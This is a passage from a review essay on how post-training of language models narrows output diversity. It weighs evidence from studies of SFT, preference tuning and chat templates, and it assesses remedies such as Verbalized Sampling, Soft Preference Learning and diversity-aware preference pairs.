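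Training on another model's answers also makes it harder to separate the effects of imitation from those of human preferences. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 on human preferences before developers used its answers as examples, so a student model that copies GPT-4's bullets during SFT may be copying a habit that raters encouraged. Human preferences could therefore be the original cause even when a model loses variety during SFT.

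### The evidence against preference tuning

Earlier research put more of the blame on preference tuning. The best-known study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the study found RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

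Mozo Quesada and colleagues make a stronger claim in their study of character names. They write that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, and that after alignment, 40% to 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test get essentially one answer. They cite Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), whose abstract attributes the effect to "DPO, not SFT", but the results in Liu's paper support this much less clearly.

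Liu collected ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences. Ten completely different answers would form ten groups. The table shows, for two series of models, the average number of groups and the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

| Stage | Zephyr: groups | Zephyr: one group | Tülu 3: groups | Tülu 3: one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
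| Base model | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| After SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| After preference tuning | 8.01 | 4.0% | 9.31 | 0.5% |

For Zephyr, SFT and DPO reduced the number of groups by almost the same amount. The case against DPO depends on the increase in questions with a single group, from three to eight out of 200. For Tülu 3, the number of groups rose after DPO and RLVR, and Liu concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe.

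The figures of 40% and 79% come from a different model, Qwen3-14B, and each uses a different way of grouping its answers. Its developer has not released a version trained with SFT alone, so nobody can tell how much of either figure is due to SFT and how much to DPO. Liu does show that post-training as a whole had a large effect on this model. The share of the 200 questions for which all answers fell into a single group was 1% for the base model and 28.5% for the chatbot.

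Grouping answers by shared wording also misses the main change in OLMo 3, whose answers became more alike in content while their wording stayed varied. Using embeddings, Qiu and colleagues did find that DPO brought Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 closer together. Preference tuning can reduce variety, but how much depends on the task, the measure and the variety left after earlier training.

### Ideas already in the base model

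Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave the 100 requests from the hivemind study to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. For most requests, a single model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after SFT, and later training stages raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests drew the most similar answers at every stage.

In one set of sample answers, bold text became more common by the end of training. Lambert's Tülu 3 example showed the same change, so the content of a model's answers may settle before their layout. But Qiu and colleagues traced many habits with headings and stock phrases to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so preference tuning doesn't explain all of the layout.

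To see what a model can learn from examples, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected for those topics. The tuned model still produced one image clearly more often than any other for every topic except hope.

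The researchers then added one example metaphor for each topic and retrained the model. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers when it was already the model's most common image for that topic, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt strange food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river.

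The model did learn the sandwich when the same example appeared five to seven times, so the researchers go too far in concluding from these results that SFT can reveal and strengthen a repeated idea but not introduce one. Commercial training sets are vastly larger, and a phrase the teacher uses often could easily appear in them more than seven times.

Their tests of base models are more persuasive. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. A base model can evidently produce a narrow, assistant-like set of answers when the text looks like a chatbot's reply. However, the evidence covers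 only five topics, and one would most expect a base model to have favourites among familiar metaphors.

Stock characters in fiction are harder to explain as habits learned from example answers. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* reports that the name Elara occurred about once per million words in the fiction in OLMo 3's original training data and 108 times per million in its post-training fiction. In stories by OLMo 3 and three commercial models, it occurred 1,221 times per million words. Post-training must have raised the name's frequency well above its rate in the examples.

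These stock words also appeared in a larger share of stories at each later stage, rising from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This suggests that preference tuning helped to spread them. But the researchers counted only the accepted story in each preference pair. If the name Elara was just as common in the rejected stories, DPO would not have trained the model to favour it.

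### The effect of chat markers

The format of the input can make answers less varied even when the model does not change. Software wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, before passing it to the model. The same markers surround every example during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the model could learn to associate them with the style of those examples.

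Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same requests with and without chat-format markers. Answers to the plain requests were more varied in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When one model was asked 1,024 times to "generate a random news" headline, the plain request produced sport, health and politics, while the chat version produced mostly science. One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3, had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. Its answers to plain requests were still more varied in eight of the nine tasks, so the effect does not require preference tuning.

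The markers' exact form mattered little. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety only slightly, and the plain words "user" and "assistant" still kept it low. Fortier and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put a cheerful assistant's opening in front of a base model.

A model that has always seen chat markers may stop behaving like an assistant without them, so some of the extra variety could be poor answers. Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the same examples without any markers, which makes it possible to check this. The table gives average embedding distances for two groups of tasks, and scores for mathematics and for following instructions.

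| Examples in training | Request | Stories | Commonsense tasks | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With markers | With markers | 0.39 | 0.44 | 39% | 31% |
| With markers | Plain | 0.49 | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.44 | 0.57 | 44% | 31% |

The objection is partly right. Removing the markers from a model trained with them made its answers more varied but much less reliable. The model trained without markers did not lose reliability and still gave more varied answers than the ordinary chat version, though for stories the gain was only about half as large. That model was worse at writing code, and the test covers only one small model, but the results suggest that the markers themselves cause some of the narrowing.

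### Habits a user can override

It matters to users whether a model can drop a habit when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish two problems. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral requests concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model also becomes worse at taking another perspective when the user explicitly asks for it. An assistant that suggests meat dishes by default is still useful to a vegan if it switches to vegan dishes when asked.

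The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. After SFT on a small part of the data, the models chose that side on nearly all neutral questions. They also became steadily worse at following instructions to take the other side. Both problems extended to topics absent from the training data, and DPO and RLHF also produced them.

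When an instruction failed, the model usually couldn't identify which answer matched the requested value. Extra training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a consistent default without making it hard to override.

The training concerned values and was deliberately extreme, with every SFT example favouring the same side, but Dierking and colleagues' distinction applies equally well to layout. A chatbot that uses bullets until someone asks for paragraphs has a narrow default. Complaints on OpenAI's forum describe the more serious problem, in which the chatbot used bullets even though the user had asked for paragraphs.

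### Are em dashes left over from Markdown?

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models from five companies write essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to use flowing paragraphs and no Markdown. The instruction eliminated headings, bullets and bold text in eleven models and nearly eliminated them in the twelfth. Users can therefore override the default of heavy formatting in short, single requests like these.

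Em dashes were less predictable. Freeburg hypothesizes that they are left over from Markdown when a model has to write prose. Much of the text that models learn from uses Markdown, where hyphens and dashes separate items and sections. The em dash marks a similar break but is acceptable in prose and isn't part of Markdown, so a model told not to use formatting can still use it. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

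The results only partly fit. When Markdown was banned, five models kept most of their em dashes, five cut them by about 80% or more, and two Llama models had used none before the ban. Freeburg then also told four of the models not to use em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
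| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept using em dashes even after a direct ban, but this doesn't show that the habit came from Markdown. Models might keep using any punctuation that the first instruction didn't mention, so the test needed a comparison with semicolons or brackets. The hypothesis also fits almost any result, because Freeburg attributes high rates of em dashes to post-training that strengthened the habit and low rates to post-training that weakened it. Freeburg acknowledges that this makes the hypothesis difficult to test.

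Comparing base and tuned models gives little support for the idea that Markdown use leads to em dash use. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used plenty of Markdown but only four em dashes in 8,186 words (about 0.5 per 1,000), far below the average of 3.23 per 1,000 in Freeburg's sample of human essays. Tuning reduced the model's use of both. Across the twelve models, those that used more Markdown tended to use more em dashes (a correlation of 0.57), but with so few models this could be chance, or companies may have tuned both habits together.

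A rival explanation, which Freeburg also discusses, is that models learned em dashes from digitised books of the nineteenth century, when writers used them heavily. A base model trained mainly on such books, with almost no Markdown, could help decide between the two explanations. Freeburg's hypothesis predicts few em dashes in its output, and the rival explanation predicts many.

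## Whether less variety means less value

A chatbot that gives fewer different answers than its base model may still be more useful, because many of the answers it no longer gives were wrong or incoherent. Effective diversity measures variety only among answers that meet a quality bar.

Suppose a base model and a tuned chatbot each answer "What should I cook tonight?" twenty times. The base model never repeats itself, but sixteen of its answers are useless, such as half a shopping list or a second question about dinner. The chatbot's answers are all sensible but suggest only seven dishes.

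| | Base model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 20 | 7 |
| Usable answers | 4 | 20 |
| Different usable answers | 4 | 7 |

The chatbot has more effective diversity than the base model, despite having less raw variety and repeating itself far more within its good answers. With more tries, the base model could overtake the chatbot. After 100 tries, the base model might have suggested twenty different dinners, while the chatbot might still be suggesting the same seven. Someone who has to read every answer is better off with the chatbot, but a developer whose software can easily discard the bad ones may prefer the base model.

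### Variety among good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured effective diversity in programs and stories. Each of its 108 programming tasks described the input a function would receive, such as a list of groups of four numbers, but left open what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without an error on every test input and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test.

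Every kind of post-training raised effective diversity above the base model's level. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than those with SFT alone, while DPO's advantage over SFT was only 0.4 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models were generally more repetitive than those from SFT models. The preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity because many more of their programs were valid. The quality requirement was low, since a function that only counted its inputs would have passed.

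One version of the score compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program plus sixteen broken programs would score 52%, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. A model could therefore raise this version of the score without any new ideas, by increasing its share of working programs from a tenth to a half.

For stories, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The score multiplies the difference between two stories by both quality ratings. These are the results, out of 100, for models built on Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained no examples:

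| Version | Quality | Raw variety | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19 |
| Meta's own chatbot | 37 | 48 | 6 |

The final Tülu 3 model had about a third of the base model's raw variety but nearly twice its effective diversity. SFT accounted for all of that gain. Preference tuning then made the stories better but more alike, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The gain also depends on the score counting quality twice. The averages in the table suggest that the base and final models would score about the same if quality counted once.

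Shypula and colleagues report that preference tuning significantly increased effective diversity over SFT in stories, but their raw scores don't show this. They allow twelve comparisons between SFT and DPO models with the same base model and prompt, and the DPO model scored higher in six and lower in six. Meta's Llama 3.1 chatbots scored below their base models in all six comparisons, partly because the judge rated their stories surprisingly poorly. There is good evidence that post-training can increase effective diversity, but the evidence that preference tuning adds to the gain from SFT comes mainly from code.

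### How much of the lost variety was error

In their study of OLMo 3, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the average embedding distance *D* among all sixteen answers to a question, and again among the correct ones only. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is:

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{all}}^{\text{tuned}}}$$

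If the distance between answers fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.18 to 0.10 among correct ones, 40% of the loss in variety would come from correct answers becoming more alike and the other 60% from fewer mistakes.

The actual share was 83.4% on a test of following instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. These figures are approximate because distance can only be measured where a model has at least two correct answers. The base model's correct answers probably came mostly from the easier questions, so the two models' averages may not cover quite the same questions.

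Varied attempts can be valuable even when success is clearly defined. On the second set of programming problems, OLMo 3's Think model solved 87.7% on the first try, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With sixteen tries, the Instruct model solved more, 98.2% against 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues say this is because the Think model's extra attempts were nearly identical.

Stories have no correct answer to filter by. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time, but the Vendi score for sixteen of them was only about 2.6, 63% below the base model's 6.9. Some of the lost variety may have been bad writing, because the Vendi score doesn't measure quality. Tuning is a clear improvement for a reader who wants one story, but someone who asks for sixteen will get much less variety than sixteen stories would suggest.

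### Where tuned models fall short

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 chatbots, since superseded, on 1,100 requests with many good answers. Each model answered ten times, and a classifier grouped answers that would be interchangeable to a user. The researchers then calculated a score called utility, which rewards both quality and novelty:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

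Here *u* is an answer's quality from 1 to 10, *n* is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times has a utility of 1.8, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 4 has a utility of 4. Someone who wanted only one answer would prefer the first model, so the ranking depends on how many answers people want.

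| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many different answers as GPT-4o but had lower utility, which illustrates the problem with raw variety. However, Gemma 2 2B beat the much larger Gemma 2 27B on both measures, whereas Shypula and colleagues found that larger models usually had more effective diversity. The Gemma scores may be less reliable because the reward model that rated quality was built on Gemma 2. The classifier also disagreed with human labels in 21% of test cases.

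The researchers wrote eight answers to each of 100 requests, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution. The study included no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the models' lower variety. Its results are compatible with those of Shypula and colleagues, because a chatbot can offer more good answers than its base model and still offer fewer than a small group of colleagues.

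*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base models with tuned versions. In a game of hide-and-seek, the opponent knew the model's probabilities and always searched its most likely hiding place. A perfectly random player would win about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of the time, its Tülu 3 version won 53.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 33.2% after full post-training, and Meta's chatbot won 31.0%. Base models also lost less heavily at rock-paper-scissors.

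In these games every legal move is acceptable, so a base model can vary its moves with almost no loss of quality. Most of the programs it wrote, by contrast, didn't work. This difference between the tasks explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The games are somewhat artificial, however, because ordinary software can generate random numbers for a chatbot.

West and Potts ran poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. People judged the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model produced the most original poem in all four contests, the most pleasant in none and the most preferred in one. Its typical poem ranked low, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. The base model might therefore be useful to an editor who can pick one poem from many, but probably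 not to a user who sees only one. Originality was almost unrelated to preference (a correlation of −0.08), so tuning on votes like these would do little to encourage it. The study's 60 poems are too few to support general conclusions about poetry.

### Which requests call for variety

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that a single measure of variety can't suit every request. They distinguish eight kinds, including these four:

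| Request | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| A problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different plots, tones or genres |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Different views |

Variety is usually a fault when a question has only one correct answer. When the researchers raised the temperature or asked for different answers, models gave about two different answers in five tries to such questions, so at least one had to be wrong. Varied explanations of the same answer can still be useful. For example, 196 always has nine divisors, but a student who doesn't follow the method using prime factors may understand a list.

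Two stories must differ in their events or characters, not just their adjectives, to count as different. Variety is harder to judge on contested questions because a single answer can contain several views. A chatbot that fairly sets out three positions on the voting age will give similar answers every time, but it leaves out fewer views than one that always argues for the same position. Both chatbots would score as equally repetitive on a measure of similarity between answers.

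To test the scheme, Jain and colleagues had eleven people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different, without showing them the categories. AI judges that used the categories correlated with the majority view at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. The test covered only 105 pairs, all written by GPT-4o, and left out mathematics. The eleven people agreed least about creative writing, where variety is most often the goal.

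### One reader and many readers

An answer that would help each person individually the most can become a poor one when everyone receives it. A thousand people can get the same advice about freezing rice without anyone being worse off, but if a thousand applicants for one job get the same opening line for their cover letters, it no longer helps any of them.

Variety also protects a group against everyone making the same mistake. Suppose ten research teams each ask a chatbot which approach to try. The most promising approach has a 30% chance of working, and ten others each have an independent 20% chance. Each team has the best chance of success if it chooses the first approach, but if all ten choose it, the chance that any team succeeds is about 30%. If each team tries a different one of the other ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

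Experiments on writing have found a similar conflict. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a study in which Doshi and Hauser gave writers story ideas from AI. The ideas led readers to find individual stories more creative, but they also made different writers' stories more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that people who used a language model in a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues felt more productive while their ideas converged. People in such groups might not notice the convergence, because each sees only their own work.

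The effect seems to depend on the model, how people use it, and how many people use it. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with a preference-tuned model were less varied than essays written with a base model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that most of the loss in variety occurred when AI supplied the ideas. Groups of people from different language backgrounds kept their advantage in variety when they thought of the ideas themselves and used AI for other parts of the work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when everyone worked with the same AI agent, individual work improved but collective variety fell as more people adopted it.

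### Has human writing become more uniform?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect outside the laboratory, in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. About 778,000 of the texts were Reddit stories, local news articles from the website Patch and computer science abstracts, all from 2018 onwards. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its vocabulary and sentences, then tracked how much these scores varied between texts each month.

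| | Reddit stories | Patch news | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in variation before ChatGPT | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Already falling |
| Immediate drop at ChatGPT's launch | No | Yes | No |
| Downward shift in the later trend | Yes | Yes, barely significant | Yes |
| Past AI use helps predict variation | Yes | No | Yes |

The downward shift in all three collections fits the idea that AI made writing more uniform, but the timing can't establish the cause. There was no comparison group of writers without access to chatbots, and other things changed over the same years, such as who was writing and about what. The sudden drop in Patch's articles fits the idea especially poorly, because few contributors could have adopted ChatGPT in its first weeks. A change at the website might explain it better.

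The last row of the table reports a Granger test, which checks whether past AI use improves a forecast that already includes past variation. A positive result shows that one trend helps predict another, but a third factor could drive both. The Reddit result is also fragile. The test used the previous 20 months of AI use, although the data ended only 24 months after ChatGPT's launch. It also estimated about 40 quantities from about 60 months of observations.

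The measure of AI use has a further problem. It came from software that flags unusually predictable text, so if people began writing more predictably for some other reason, the software could wrongly flag their writing as AI-generated. Sourati and colleagues reply that they compared the amount of predictable text with the variation between texts, which are different quantities. That reduces the overlap between the two measures but doesn't remove the risk of false detections.

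The study's rewriting experiment is better evidence about cause. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, rewriting cut variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. But in the detailed results for two of the prompts, which asked for a rephrasing or for better grammar, variation fell in only eleven of twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text. Ten of those falls were statistically significant. In the twelfth combination, Llama 3 made the abstracts 23% more varied. The experiment shows that AI editing can make a collection of texts more uniform, but not how often people accept a complete rewrite. Newer models may also edit differently.

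The rewrites appeared to keep the original meaning, since 87% had an embedding similarity above 0.95, but embeddings can miss important changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models changed what writers meant, and that heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. If that happens widely, people's opinions could become less varied, as well as their style.

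Rewriting also removed clues about the writer. Programs trained on the original texts were about six percentage points less accurate at inferring traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from the rewritten versions, and they more often classified the writers as older, male or Democratic. Part of the drop may be because the programs had been trained only on unedited text. Psychologists who study people through their writing would lose useful information, though a job applicant might prefer to reveal less.

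## Whether variety can be restored without losing helpfulness

Some people suspect that a chatbot cannot be tuned to be helpful without also becoming formulaic. The argument runs as follows:

1. People and AI judges prefer structured and familiar answers.
2. A reward model trained on their judgments keeps this preference or enlarges it.
3. Optimisation concentrates the chatbot's answers on whatever scores highest.
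4. The same form scores highest for most requests.
5. Preference tuning therefore produces templates.

Each premise can be disputed. The preference for structure is small in most large collections of votes, and some of it may be a preference for better content. Developers can correct a reward model, for example by scoring format separately and discarding that score. Optimisation narrows the answers sharply only when the KL penalty is weak relative to the differences in score. The best format also depends on the request, since bold text seems to help in advice but not in translations.

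These objections weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a small bias can still add up over a training run. Testing remedies is more direct. If a method makes answers more varied without making them worse, the conflict is avoidable. If quality falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may be a poor one or the judge of quality may favour familiar text.

### Asking for several answers at once

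The easiest remedy is to change only the request. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed alongside their theory of typicality bias, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. In their example, asking for one joke five separate times produced the same pun about a mugged coffee each time, while asking once for five jokes with probabilities produced five different ones.

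They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore produces a familiar joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities produces a varied set, which should resemble the range of jokes in the original training text. To check this, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large public training corpus, while direct requests kept producing a few states such as California and Texas.

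The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage, for a mix of commercial and open models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, but a plain list achieved between 59% and 89% of that gain. People also rated how different the outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4. The plain list accounted for nearly all of the increase in ratings for jokes (1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 with probabilities) but almost none of it for stories (2.74, 2.76 and 3.06).

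An AI judge rated the poems about equally good with and without probabilities. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce several answers at once. The quality of larger models' writing fell less, and some versions of the method improved it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a base model's variety Verbalized Sampling could recover. On the poem task, the 70-billion-parameter base model behind Tülu 3 scored 45.4 for variety. After DPO, single requests to the tuned model produced poems that scored 10.8, or 24% of the base level, while Verbalized Sampling reached 66.8% of that level. Much of the base model's range therefore survived tuning, and some of the variety that was not recovered probably came from bad poems.

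*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for stories. Asking tuned Qwen and Llama models for several stories in one conversation made the stories more varied, but still less varied than those of the base models.

It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking the model for every answer it could generate. Its measure, coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. If 50 attempts produce 20 distinct answers, each rated 5 out of 10, coverage is 100/500, or 20%. The next table gives coverage for 200 answers to each open-ended request.

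| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| System prompt asking for all responses | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities (Verbalized Sampling's own wording) | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The plain request did best with both models. Adding probabilities lowered coverage with one wording and raised it slightly with the other, so the probabilities can't be the main reason the method works. The two studies are still compatible, because Liu and colleagues counted distinct answers, most of them short, whereas the human raters in the other study saw the clearest benefit from probabilities in poems and stories. In both studies, models gave more varied answers when they wrote them in a single response, which lets a model take account of what it has already written.

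However, listing lowers the quality of answers. For a model picked at random from 18 open ones, asking for all the answers in a list instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers out of 50 from about 14 to 28, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers also became shorter, and those later in a list were worse than those near the top. The added variety is probably worth the lower quality for someone looking for gift ideas, but not for someone who needs one good paragraph.

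Choosing a model for each request can also help. The best single model reached a coverage of 23.8%, while always picking the best of the 18 models for each request would have reached 33.0%. A program that tried to predict the best model from the request alone reached 26.3%.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature often adds errors faster than it adds good alternatives. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem in 14 models to how they rank possible next words. A few acceptable words get most of the probability, while many others are far down the ranking, mixed in with words that would spoil the answer. A higher temperature shifts probability from the top words to those further down, but much of it goes to the bad ones.

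Some sampling methods cut off the bottom of the ranking to avoid this. A stricter cutoff excludes more bad words but also discards more good ones, and these losses compound as the answer gets longer. If a strict cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the acceptable answers can still appear. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a general version of this result, but their measurements followed the branches for only three steps and relied on an AI judge to decide what was acceptable. The actual loss over a full answer is uncertain.

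### Changing what training aims for

Other remedies change the training itself. The KL penalty rewards variety and closeness to the reference policy with a single weight, β. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues developed, gives variety a separate weight, written here as η:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y) \;+\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

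Ordinary preference tuning is the case where η equals β. When a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the optimum becomes:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\eta} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

In the earlier example, raters split 60/40 and the reference policy gave the majority's answer 10% of the time. Ordinary tuning produced that answer 87% of the time at β = 0.1 and 14% of the time at β = 1. With β at 0.1 and η at 1, the share is 55%, much closer to the raters' 60%.

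Slocum and colleagues found that settings this high made the answers worse, perhaps because some disagreement among raters is error. They found that intermediate settings worked best.

Soft Preference Learning was tested by tuning a version of Mistral 7B and comparing three measures of variety with three of quality. It gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations, and beat all the other sampling methods tested in six. More variety still reduced quality eventually, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, unlike those sampled at high temperatures.

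Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. But on hard school-level problems, with 128 attempts at each problem, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than ordinary DPO and 4% better than DPO with a higher temperature. The more varied models did worse on the first attempt but better over many attempts, so they help most when someone can check the answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the scores instead. They set a threshold for a good answer and, among the answers that reach it, find the one that the reference policy gives most often, *z*. Every good answer *y* then gets a new score:

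$$r'(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second term exactly offsets an answer's lower starting probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. If 40% of the reference policy's answers compare time to a river, 10% compare it to a sculptor, and β is 0.1, the sculptor's score becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points, higher than the river's. By design, the method also removes differences in quality above the threshold, which makes an adequate answer as likely as an excellent one.

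In an experiment where a model had to choose between 1 and 2, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that chose only one number. With the new scores, in many runs the model chose both about equally often. The results for a small Qwen chatbot were less clear.

| Version | Score from the training reward model | Score from a second reward model | Embedding distance | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
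| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| Rescaled scores, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| Rescaled scores, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GX-Chen and colleagues write on the project's website that the method "improves diversity with no loss in quality". Scores from the second reward model, which was not used in training, support the claim about quality. The evidence on variety is mixed, because the number of different kinds of answer rose clearly only with forward KL, and embedding distance did not recover with either version of the method.

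This may be because the method makes texts equally likely rather than ideas. If a model can phrase one idea in a thousand good ways and another in ten, giving every phrasing the same probability makes the first idea a hundred times as likely as the second.

### Changing the training examples

Developers can also keep the same objective and choose different preference pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, had a model write many answers to each request and scored them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, instead picks the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the loser. If most of the high-scoring dinner suggestions are lentil soup and one is mushroom curry, DivPO picks the curry as the winner.

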